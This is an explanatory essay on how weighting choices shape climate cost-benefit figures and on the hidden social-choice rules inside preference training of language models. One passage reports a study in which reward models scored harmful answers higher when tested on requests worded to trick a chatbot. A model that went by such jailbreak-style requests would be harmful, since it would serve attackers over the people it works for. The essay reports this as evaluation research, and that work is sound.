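The test doesn't really avoid comparing people, either. Millner and Heal write the weight on a person's dollar as the wellbeing it brings that person, multiplied by the value society places on that person's wellbeing. Adding up unweighted dollars makes this product the same for everyone. If a dollar brings a poorer person 50 times as much wellbeing as a richer person, society must value the poorer person's wellbeing at a fiftieth of the richer person's. Negishi weights give the same result.

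A better defence is that governments have more efficient ways to help poor people than climate policy. On this view, economists should look for the climate policy that makes the world richest overall and leave distribution to taxes and benefits. This argument is fairly convincing within a country whose government can tax and spend, but much weaker between countries, because no government can tax Americans to compensate Mozambicans. The Paris Agreement provides for climate finance, but Zito Guerriero and colleagues doubt that the payments will be large enough to justify ignoring the weights.

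Someone who wants to count dollars equally could also do so consistently. One of Stanton's proposals is to maximise money instead of wellbeing, which would remove η from comparisons between generations too and leave only δ in the Ramsey rule. With Nordhaus's values from 2007, the discount rate would drop from 5.5% to 1.5%, and preventing $1 million of harm in a century would be worth $226,000 today instead of $4,700. An economist who takes the discount rate from markets would reject this step, since for them the rate describes what investments earn. But anyone who justifies a high rate by saying that our descendants will be rich cannot make that objection.

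### One parameter with three jobs

Because η governs time, inequality and risk all at once, raising it can push the SCC up or down.

Suppose that in a century the richer person's descendant consumes $200,000, the poorer person's consumes $4,000, and each loses 5% of that to climate change. The table gives their losses in the dollars of today's richer person, with δ set to zero.

| η | Rich descendant's loss of $10,000 | Poor descendant's loss of $200 | Total |
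|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $200 | $10,200 |
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $625 | $31,250 | $31,875 |

The rich descendant's loss shrinks as η rises because they are richer than the reference person. The poor descendant's loss grows because they are still poorer than that person, even after a century of growth. The total falls and then rises. Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) found the same U-shape when they varied η in a full climate model.

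Growth can also change how unequal each generation is. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality under Economic Uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom, 2022) finds that the discount rate should be lower if growth widens inequality within a generation and higher if growth narrows it.

A modeller who uses one η for everything may get weights that few people would defend. At η = 1.5, an ordinary value in debates about discounting, a dollar lost by someone who consumes $1,000 counts 354 times as much as a dollar lost by someone who consumes $50,000. By this weighting, the richer person should give up a dollar even if only 0.3 cents of it reaches the poorer one.

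In *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Anthoff and Emmerling (2019) therefore keep η for comparisons over time and add a separate parameter, γ, for comparisons between regions. For each year, they first find the level of consumption that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. With γ = 0.7, for example, $50,000 for one person and $1,000 for another is as good as about $12,200 each, although the average is $25,500. They then use η to compare these levels across years. Setting γ equal to η gives ordinary equity weighting, and setting it to zero gives the usual unweighted SCC.

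In the 2016 working-paper version, Anthoff and Emmerling set δ to 1.5% and η to 1.5, which roughly matches market interest rates in RICE, and set γ to 0.7. With the United States as the reference, the SCC rises from $15.70 to $41.20 in RICE and from $3.00 to $7.60 in another model, FUND. The SCC is more than five times as high in RICE as in FUND, but it grows by a factor of about two and a half in both. Because η stays fixed, raising γ now has only one effect, and the U-shape disappears.

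It is harder to say how high γ should be. Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek's *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* reviews 24 studies that infer inequality aversion from policies, surveys and experiments. Estimates based on a country's whole tax system or income distribution are mostly between 1 and 2, while those based on gifts from one group to another, especially foreign aid, are usually below 1. Anthoff and Emmerling's value of 0.7 matches an estimate based on foreign aid.

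Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies reflect what people believe is good, and it seems particularly doubtful for foreign aid. A government that wants to know how much it should count harm to foreigners can't learn this from how little aid it gives them now. With a γ of 0.7, the poorer person's dollar still counts 15 times as much as the richer person's, but the SCC then partly reflects the donors' reluctance to give.

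### Who suffers the damage and who pays

Regions are a crude way to represent inequality. In *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (2017), Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues divided each of RICE's 12 regions into five income groups and varied how damage and the cost of cutting emissions were split among them.

They illustrate this with a region of two equally large groups, one consuming $4,000 per person and the other $40,000. If climate change costs the region 5% of its consumption, the loss is $2,200 for each pair of people. If losses are proportional to income, the poorer person loses $200 and the richer one $2,000. If they are inversely proportional, the poorer person loses $2,000, which is half of their consumption. The region's total loss is the same in both cases, so a modeller who uses regional averages would see no difference.

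The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested in 1995 that more concern for the poor might call for faster emission cuts instead of slower ones, once economists accounted for inequality within each generation. Budolfson and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. With δ at 2%, raising η increased the best carbon price if damage fell mainly on the poor or if the rich paid most of the costs of cutting emissions. With δ at zero, raising η always lowered the price, because that planner already prevents most of the damage and extra concern for the poor mainly protects poor people today from the costs of the cuts.

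They also compared how much the best carbon price depends on who bears the damage and on how severe a catastrophe is. In standard RICE, a typical region loses about 4% of its output at 4°C of warming and 8% at 6°C. In the two catastrophes they tested, the world loses half its output at either 6°C or 4°C. For η above 1, these disasters changed the best carbon price less than shifting damage between rich and poor did. When the damage fell mostly on the poor, adding a catastrophe made almost no difference, because the best policy already kept warming too low to trigger it.

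In an earlier study, the same five researchers found that if damage within each region is inversely proportional to income, Nordhaus's δ and η lead to about as much effort as Stern's values do in the ordinary regional model. The distribution of damage can therefore matter as much as the discount rate, and economists have studied it far less.

None of this refutes Weitzman's argument about insurance. He worried that nobody knows where disaster begins, whereas a planner who knows it begins at 4°C can stop short of it. The study also considers only the best policy, and warming could still reach dangerous levels if a government did too little. Its results are strong evidence that averages leave out a great deal, but they don't show that catastrophes are unimportant.

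Governments partly control how the costs are distributed. In rich countries, a carbon tax alone tends to hit poorer households harder. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone, most households may gain. That would make the tax fairer and also change the best carbon price.

### Official use

Britain used equity weights in its first official SCC in 2002, and its guidance still allows them in cost-benefit analysis. Germany applies them in its official SCC, with German income as the reference. In November 2023, the White House budget office revised its general guidance, Circular A-4, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, which the United States had never done before. The next administration withdrew the revision in 2025.

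The 2023 guidance made weighting optional, but an agency that used weights had to apply them to all costs and benefits. It could present the weighted result as its main analysis or as a test alongside the usual one. The guidance suggested an η of 1.4, which would make a dollar count about 2.6 times as much for people on half the US median income as for people on the median.

Within the United States, such weights are above one for half the population and below one for the rest. For carbon emissions, nearly all the weights are above one, because the median American is richer than about 90% of the world's people. Prest and colleagues applied the proposed weights to each country's damage in GIVE, one of the three models behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's SCC of $190 a tonne. The SCC rose nearly eightfold. It ranged from $400 a tonne with a δ of 1.5% to more than $1,300 with a δ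 of 0.1%.

The eightfold increase comes from equity weighting alone, because Prest and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted figures with the same δ and η. The increase is almost the same whatever δ is, but it depends heavily on η. Equity weighting multiplies the SCC by roughly 4 to 10 when η is between 1 and 1.5, and by more than 25 when η is 2. Anthoff and Emmerling's much smaller increase is mostly due to their γ of 0.7.

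The $1,300 is measured in a typical American's dollars, so it is comparable only with costs that typical Americans pay. India's output per person was about a seventeenth of the US level in 2014. At η = 1.4 and that income ratio, $1,300 to an American is equivalent to about $25 to an Indian, much less than the unweighted SCC. If India adopted the American figure as a carbon tax, it would impose costs on poor people that exceed the benefits under the same weights.

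This probably also explains why Lang's uniform carbon price rises by only 15%. In Lang's calculation, equal treatment gives more weight to both the damage in poor countries and the cost of cutting emissions there. A weighted SCC in US dollars measures only the damage, so whoever uses the figure has to weight the costs separately.

Equity weights also depend on whose harm counts. A government can ignore harm to foreigners, count it dollar for dollar like harm to its own citizens, or weight it by income. Prest and colleagues note that moving from the first option to the second can change the US figure tenfold, and that moving from the second to the third can have a similar effect.

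### Why equity weights became rare

Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined 515 studies with original SCC estimates. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used some kind of equity weighting, compared with fewer than 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025. The researchers did not test what caused the decline.

This is surprising, because the method requires no new ethical premise. A modeller who discounts future losses because people will be richer has already accepted that a dollar matters less to the rich. The weights require data on who suffers the damage, but these data have improved since 2000, and computing power is hardly an obstacle.

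Economists most often justify leaving out the weights by citing the Kaldor–Hicks test, but they knew that test just as well in 2000. The awkwardness of using one η for everything can't be the main reason either, because Anthoff and Emmerling had offered a way around it by 2016 and the weights remained rare.

Part of the decline may come from a change in the kinds of studies being published. A researcher who adds a new climate mechanism to a one-region model like DICE has no regions to weight, so more such papers would lower the share even if nobody had changed their mind about weighting. Demand from American agencies may also have contributed. They wanted an SCC that they could compare with ordinary, unweighted compliance costs, and researchers who hoped to influence them had reason to supply one.

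Testing several discount rates has also become less common. In the 2000s, about 60% of SCC studies reported results for more than one rate, whereas more than half of those from 2015 to 2025 used only one. This suggests that researchers have become less interested in testing ethical assumptions in general, perhaps because many now adopt the assumptions built into the model they use.

The size of the numbers probably discourages people as well. A government that weighted all harm to foreigners at η = 1.4 would apparently have to give away a large share of its budget, and no rich country comes close to doing so. Critics can reasonably ask why climate policy alone should follow this rule. One answer is that emissions cause the harm, and people usually owe more for damage they do than for poverty they didn't create. But equity weights depend only on income, so this answer relies on a consideration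 that the formula leaves out.

Most researchers have kept η between generations, where it usually lowers the SCC, but dropped it between rich and poor people alive at the same time, where it usually raises the SCC. Stanton suggested publishing results both with and without Negishi weights. Researchers could do the same with equity weights, so that ministers could see how much of a carbon price depends on counting a dollar the same for rich and poor people.

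## Putting a value on lives and other things without a market price

Equity weights multiply losses that economists have already expressed in dollars, which is harder to do for a death in a heatwave than for a lost harvest because a death has no market price. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) reports that deaths account for 50–80% of the damage in the newest models behind the social cost of carbon (SCC). Older models included few deaths or none, so economists could mostly avoid deciding how much a death should count.

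### What people pay for a little more safety

Economists start with small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then $1 million.

Most estimates come from wages. If roofers earn $500 a year more than similar workers and face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, their VSL is $5 million. Other studies use sales of safety products or ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the average American's VSL in 2020 at $10.05 million.

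Few poor countries have such studies, so economists usually scale the American figure by income:

VSL in a country = US VSL × (income in that country / US income)^ε

The exponent ε measures how fast the VSL rises with income. People with more money pay more for safety because each dollar they spend means giving up less. A poorer person's lower VSL therefore reflects having less money, not caring less about staying alive.

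The EPA sets ε to 1, which makes the VSL proportional to income, but the evidence supports a range of values. *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* (John, Koerber and Schad, 2019) reviewed 16 studies that pool earlier results and concluded that ε probably lies between 0.2 and 1. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* puts it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. For someone with a fiftieth of the American income, the VSL is about $200,000 if ε is 1 and $1.4 million if ε is 0.5.

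In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome (2024) rejects the claim, often made by agencies, that a VSL is a price for small risks and not for lives. He compares a threat that will kill a random member of a group with one that will kill a particular member. If the members are alike, preventing either threat saves one life and does the same amount of good. Fairness may favour the person who faces certain death, but Broome treats that as a separate consideration. A risk of death is bad only because death is bad, so putting a price on the risk also puts a price on the life.

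### The dispute of 1995

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its Second Assessment. David Pearce, the economist who had proposed that the rights of future generations should limit the climate calculation, led the chapter on the damage from warming. A box in the chapter suggested that, as a first approximation, a country's value of a statistical life (VSL) is proportional to its income.

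Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, published the figures days before governments met in Geneva to approve a summary. The economists had valued a life at £940,000 in Europe or North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, gave the range as $1.5 million to $100,000, also 15 to 1. Broome puts the ratio higher, at about 20 Indian lives to one American, probably because he compares two countries instead of two broad groups.

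India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers before a climate conference that April, calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called them "ludicrous". In Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary and demanded one value for every life, preferably the higher one.

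They also worried about how the figures would affect policy. The chapter estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cost 1.5–2% of world output a year. Some estimates of the cost of preventing this were higher, so Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, feared governments would conclude that letting warming happen was cheaper than stopping it. David Pearce replied that the chapter contained plenty to justify action, which he had often called for himself.

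In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, Meyer and Cooper (1995) made the critics' case in detail. They valued every life at $1.5 million and objected to asking victims what they would pay to avoid harm. Since polluters cause the damage, they argued that economists should instead ask what compensation people would accept. That question treats safety as something people already have a right to, rather than something they have to buy. A villager who earns $1,000 a year can't pay $5,000 for safety but can refuse to give it up for that amount.

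Meyer and Cooper estimated the damage in 2050 at 12–130% of world output. That range is poor evidence of how much the value placed on life affects the estimate, because they also changed assumptions about warming and priced other losses, such as wetlands, at rich-country rates. The damage can exceed 100% of output only because it includes compensation that isn't limited by what people earn, so the upper figure can't be a forecast of lost income.

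David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He accepted that a common value could be legitimate, but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He saw no scientific basis for applying the highest value everywhere, and thought using an average would hardly change the conclusions.

The governments eventually approved a different summary, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, while the box in the chapter stayed as it was. They stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. They also noted that using a single value for every life could leave total damage unchanged if it were set at the world average, but would raise the total several-fold if it were set at the rich-country level.

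Replacing each country's VSL with an average changes the total if people in rich and poor countries die at different rates. Suppose two countries have equal populations and VSLs of $1.5 million and $100,000, so the average is $800,000. If ten people die in each, the total is $16 million whether we use the separate values or the average. If two die in the rich country and 18 in the poor one, the separate values give $4.8 million and the average still gives $16 million. David Pearce's claim therefore holds only if warming kills rich and poor people at similar rates. Bressler's model projects that 83% of the deaths will occur in low and lower-middle-income countries.

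Broome thinks critics misunderstood the authors, who were reporting what people pay, not what lives are worth. The box explained that weights inversely related to income would make all lives count equally, and Broome believes a little editing could have prevented the row. His argument defends the box better than the chapter's total, because the estimate of 1.5–2% came from adding up damages without such weights. The unequal values therefore affected the figure that ministers were most likely to remember.

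The IPCC's 2001 report recommended using the same value of life in every country, and its 2014 report suggested giving a healthy year of life the same value everywhere. Broome found nothing on the subject in the sixth assessment. He believes the controversy is part of why economists lost their influence over international climate targets.

### How much the choice matters now

Bressler estimates that emitting 7,309 tonnes of CO2, about the lifetime emissions of 5.7 average Americans, will cause one death by 2300. Niger would have nearly twice as many deaths from emissions as all of Europe. Yet under the EPA's method, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. Bressler calculated the SCC for 2025 in four ways, keeping the deaths, δ and η the same.

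| Method | How it values a death | SCC |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | In proportion to the country's income | $237 |
| One value for all | At the world's average VSL | $380 |
| Equity weights | By income, then adjusted for what a dollar is worth to the person | $3,567 |
| Prioritarian weights | As with equity weights, plus extra priority for people who are worse off | $11,839 |

The highest figure is fifty times the lowest. Ordinary equity weights produce a fifteenfold increase, and the extra priority in the last row produces the rest. Zito Guerriero and colleagues, however, attribute the whole increase to equity weights.

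Bressler concludes that discounting now matters less than how lives are valued, since switching from Nordhaus's δ and η to Stern's only quadruples the SCC in the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the use of an average American's dollars accounts for part of the size of the two weighted figures. But the increase from $237 to $380 is still 60%, and it comes entirely from counting deaths equally, without a change of unit.

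Equity weights don't always make lives count equally. If ε is 1, someone who consumes $1,000 a year has a VSL one-fiftieth that of someone who consumes $50,000. At η = 1, the poorer person's weight is 50, so the two lives count equally. At η = 1.4, the value in the 2023 US guidance, the weight is about 239, so the poorer person's life counts almost five times as much. The two lives count equally only when η equals ε, which isn't guaranteed.

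Using one VSL for everyone avoids this but can make poor people pay for safety when they need the money more for other things. Suppose a safety measure costs a villager $50, and the villager would pay only $10 for it because food is more urgent. A government that applied the world's average VSL might value the measure at $100 and make the villager pay. Broome would instead multiply all of a person's gains and losses by the same weight, which respects what that person considers urgent. He would set the weights so that each healthy year of life, rather than each life, counts equally for everyone, because saving a young person usually adds more years than saving an old one. He admits that even healthy years are not all equally good.

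The EPA defends its method with the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test. But the EPA measures incomes in dollars adjusted for local prices, and nobody can pay compensation in adjusted dollars. Bressler points out that a policy can therefore show a net gain by the EPA's method and still fail the test.

### Species, places and cultures

People buy safety indirectly, but nobody buys the survival of a species. The easiest response is to leave such things out, and Zito Guerriero and colleagues list biodiversity, migration and wildfires among the harms that models often omit. Omitting a harm has the same effect on the SCC as pricing it at zero. The resulting error can be large. Modellers once ignored deaths, which now make up most of the total.

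Pricing these goods means asking people how much they would pay, or accept, for something they have never traded. The answers depend on income, as they do for lives. Meyer and Cooper found that one of the studies behind the 1995 chapter valued a hectare of wetland in China at a tenth as much as one in a rich country, partly because it assigned less value to recreation in China.

A price that is right today may also be wrong in a century. If manufactured goods become plentiful while forests do not, each forest becomes more valuable relative to other goods. In the standard model, which John and colleagues describe, this relative value rises each year by

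(growth of consumption − growth of the natural good) / σ

where σ measures how easily people can replace nature with other goods. If consumption grows by 2% a year and forests don't grow at all, the value of a forest rises sevenfold in a century at σ = 1 and about fiftyfold at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 and a discount rate of 2%, the two effects cancel, so losing a forest in 2126 counts as much as losing one today.

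Economists can get the same result by keeping the price fixed and discounting the natural good at a lower rate. Health economists already do this in some countries. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* (Bedi, Yoden and Pandya, 2026) cites Dutch guidelines, from a 2018 review, that discount costs at 4% a year and health at 1.5%. A healthy year gained 50 years from now then counts for 47% of one gained today, compared with 14% at the 4% rate.

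That gap between the rates implies that the money value of health rises by about 2.5% a year. John and colleagues estimated a rise of only 0.3–1.5% a year for Germany. Their evidence supports a lower rate for health, but not such a large gap unless the Netherlands differs greatly from Germany. Using two discount rates can also mislead readers, who may think the government is more patient about health when it actually expects health to become more valuable.

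Another option is to report different kinds of harm side by side. The 1995 summary recommended considering multicriteria analysis, which compares policies on several scales without converting everything into money. For example, Bressler estimates that the emission cuts from the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 will save 2.8 million lives and bring benefits worth $4.7 trillion to $74 trillion, depending on how one values lives. A minister can use the estimate of lives saved without accepting any of those valuations. But if one policy saves more lives and another saves more species, the minister still has to choose between them.

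### Harms that money may not make good

In their 1995 summary, the governments warned that cultures might disappear and that nobody could measure such a loss in money. If the sea covers an atoll, its people could receive enough money to live better elsewhere and still have lost a way of life that no payment restores. Discounting makes this harder because economists must first convert every loss into an equivalent amount of consumption.

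Some philosophers go further and deny that all goods share a common scale. Joseph Raz proposed a test. Suppose a government can't say whether it would be better to save the atoll or to build $10 billion worth of hospitals. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding $1 million to the hospitals should make them the better choice. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that neither option is better, that they aren't equal in value either, and that there is no exchange rate between them.

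Economists reply that governments have to choose anyway. A government that refuses to spend $10 billion on saving the atoll has acted as if the atoll were worth less than that. If officials never state such values, they may also contradict themselves. Suppose one ministry spends $20 million for each life it saves while another refuses to spend $1 million to save a life. Moving money from the first to the second would save more lives at no extra cost. Governments also can't give every harm absolute priority over money, because almost any road or hospital carries some risk of killing someone.

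This is a strong argument for using consistent values when governments make many similar decisions, as they do about road safety. It is weaker for a unique culture, where there may be no comparable decision to be consistent with. A price worked out from a government's choice also can't show that the choice was right. Economists can represent part of the philosophers' concern by setting σ below 1 in the standard model, so that no amount of extra consumption makes up for losing the natural good completely. But someone still has to decide which goods this is true of.

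AI developers face a similar choice when they want a model to be helpful, honest and safe, though the comparison with climate economics is an inference. If they combine these aims into one reward score, a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh some danger, and any aim they leave out has no effect on the score. They can instead give the model a fixed rule, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon, that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh. But teaching biology also carries a tiny risk of helping someone build a weapon, so a rule against all such risk would ban biology lessons. Developers have to decide how likely or how direct the help must be before the rule applies, which again means trading usefulness against safety.

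## How training on human preferences weighs people against each other

A reward score that balances helpfulness against safety also balances one person's wishes against another's, usually without anyone deciding how much each person should count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes training objectives as implicit rules for combining preferences, applied through the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces.

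Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, getting a benefit of 1.0 from A and 0.9 from B. The other 40% get 1.0 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B, so a planner who maximised total welfare would choose B.

If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, and the data don't show how much the minority cared. But the standard formula for fitting a reward model assumes that people make mistakes, and make more of them when they value two answers almost equally. If people behave as it assumes, the majority picks A only 52% of the time while the minority picks B 73% of the time, so B wins by about 58 to 42.

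Strong feelings count for more here only because people with weak feelings often pick the option they like less. We can vary how often this happens by multiplying every gap in benefit by a precision β before applying the formula. In the example β is 1, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. B wins until β reaches about 16, at which point the majority picks A five times out of six. Above that, A wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could therefore reverse the result by training annotators to be more careful.

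Differences in how carefully people answer also act as weights. If half the annotators prefer A by one unit and half prefer B by one unit, A and B ought to tie. But if A's supporters have a β of 3 and B's supporters have a β of 1, A wins 61 to 39.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

When there are more than two answers, the developer has to combine many pairwise comparisons into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer.

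The proof relies on the fact that, under the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its win rate in the data. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda count. This holds exactly if the developer has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and can give each answer any score. Real training meets neither condition, but later research, including *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), treats the result as established.

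When people choose without error, the Borda count replaces each person's benefit with a percentile. An answer that someone prefers to 90% of the alternatives gets 0.9 from that person, whether it would change their life or is only slightly better than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer Americans pay for their studies. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which saves most users a little time but leaves some poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

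They also show that the problem disappears if people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer, because the Borda count then ranks answers by average benefit. This condition is plausible when answers differ slightly in style. It fails when one answer is controversial and another is not, which is when the choice of weights matters most.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that Borda can also overrule a majority. In their example, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best.

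That outcome is easier to defend than they suggest, because red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. Green's influence is harder to defend. Nobody likes green best, yet without it on the list, blue would beat red by three to two. Because a developer decides which answers annotators compare, the developer can change the winner without asking anyone a new question about red and blue. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this worse by producing the same answer in many slightly different wordings, each of which counts as another option.

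Blue's supporters could also win by lying. If they claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A split of 51 to 49 then counts as much as one of 99 to 1, so the method also discards any evidence the size of the majority might have given about how strongly people feel.

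Preference training can give hidden weights to aims in the same way as it does to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public data, in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and the one trained only on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, though nobody had decided that this was the right balance.

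The figure fell to 13.4% with a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer and uses the low end. A wide range indicates that the annotators' judgements conflict. Using the low end is similar to how a cautious climate economist treats uncertain damage, although here the spread comes from disagreement and not from ignorance about the future.

### Overruling everyone

Any ordinary voting rule ranks one option above another if every voter does. The standard method also does this when the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share, which lets them score new answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the standard method can then rank one answer above another even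 if every annotator prefers the other.

This is surprising because a model using the same features could avoid the mistake. If each person's weighted sum scores A above B, the average of those sums does too. But the developer sees people's choices, not their formulas. The fitted model mostly reflects the features that explain the most choices overall, and a feature that everyone agrees about may have little influence on it. Similarly, Jackson and Yariv's committee turned down a change that all its members wanted because it had settled on a compromise discount factor.

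Ge and colleagues also found that training can fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the reward model could have produced it. These failures occur with a wide range of loss functions, so a developer can't avoid them by switching to another common one. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the failure of unanimity in more complex reward models too.

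The theorems prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common, and annotators rarely all agree. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical method that reduces violations without eliminating them. Both methods use fixed features, but developers often train the features along with the rest of the reward model.

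### How much average benefit can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss of welfare. They put each person's benefit between 0 and 1 and assumed that everyone chooses by the standard formula with the same β. They define distortion as the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit after training. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the achievable average benefit.

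If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The limit is 1.08 at β = 1, about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. More data doesn't lower it, because populations with very different interests can produce identical choices.

For example, suppose β is 10 and 32% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 68% get 0.1 from every answer except the special one. The two groups' choices cancel out, so people split almost exactly 50–50 in every comparison. The special answer has an average benefit of 0.32 and the others 0.07, but a developer who sees only the pooled choices can't tell which answer is special.

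When nothing limits how much training can change the model, ordinary preference training has a distortion of at least about β for large β, twice the best possible. Developers usually penalise large changes, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a case in which annotators mostly compare answers that the original model would hardly ever give. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the model's own typical answers.

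A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix in head-to-head comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score. With β = 10, it guarantees at least a fifth of the best average benefit. That is a poor guarantee, although the method may do much better with real preferences than in the worst case.

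### Annotators as weights

Heal and Millner must give each person a weight wᵢ before they can combine views about δ. Developers set such weights when they recruit annotators and divide the work among them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes this precise by proving that if a model chooses between two answers in line with its fitted scores, people fare on average as if it had picked a random annotator for each request and copied that person's choice. The proof assumes that the requests in training match those in use, and that a weighted sum of features can describe each person's preferences.

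On those assumptions, someone who provides 2% of the labels for every type of request has 2% of the influence, and a user who provides none has no influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats a group's share of the feedback as its weight. It proves that a single reward model must fit a group worse as the group's share shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. In the paper's experiment, most of the simulated annotators wanted positive writing and a minority wanted concise writing. The trained model's output was very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference for concision.

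The pool of people whose preferences are used can be small. OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that it employed about 40 contractors to judge and write answers. Readers could roughly work out how much weight different people received if they knew how many people labelled, where they lived and how many comparisons each made. Knowing whether the developer took majority votes first would also help, because that changes how their preferences are combined.

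Pooling labels without weights gives more influence to people who do more labelling, just as adding up unweighted dollars gives more influence to people with more money. Both methods look neutral because nobody has to write down a judgement about how much people count. Labels are the better starting point because pooling them comes close to one person, one vote if every annotator makes the same number of comparisons and the annotators resemble the users, whereas adding up dollars does so only if everyone is equally rich.

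Even with a perfectly representative pool of careful annotators, the 60% who barely prefer A still outvote the 40% who strongly prefer B.

### Choosing the weights openly

In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) list social welfare functions among the tools AI developers could adopt, but deliberately leave the technical details to others. An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. In it, one group makes up 70% of users and another 30%.

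| Answer | Benefit to large group | Benefit to small group | Average benefit | Nash welfare | Benefit to worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.20 | **0.76** | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.74 | **0.73** | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** |

Nash welfare multiplies everyone's benefits together. The table shows it as a geometric mean, which gives the same ranking. A product falls sharply when anyone gets very little, so the rule ranks Y first, because Y triples the small group's benefit while reducing the large group's. Nash welfare is a different idea from Nash learning.

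The formula for U in the first section produces all three rankings if we replace consumption with benefit. Average benefit corresponds to η = 0, Nash welfare to η = 1, and counting only the worst-off group to an η that grows without limit. In this example, Y is best for any η between about 0.2 and 16. Protecting the worst-off group however much the other groups lose is therefore an extreme position by the standards of the climate debate, where 3 is a high value. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because climate economists apply η to consumption, whereas here it gives extra priority to people with lower wellbeing, as Bressler's prioritarian weights do.

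Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, would choose Z. It groups annotators by the pattern of their choices, fits a reward model for each group and then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using whichever weights make that sum lowest. Chambers and Echenique's rule for combining discount rates does the same, except that the planner first limits the weights to an acceptable range. A developer could also limit the weights. If the small group's weight had to be between 30% and 50%, the lowest weighted scores would be 0.60 for X, 0.70 for Y and 0.65 for Z, so the method would choose Y.

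A practical difficulty with MaxMin-RLHF is deciding which group is worst off. People's choices determine only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it could make that group look better off than all the others. The method therefore needs a common zero point, and comparisons between answers don't provide one.

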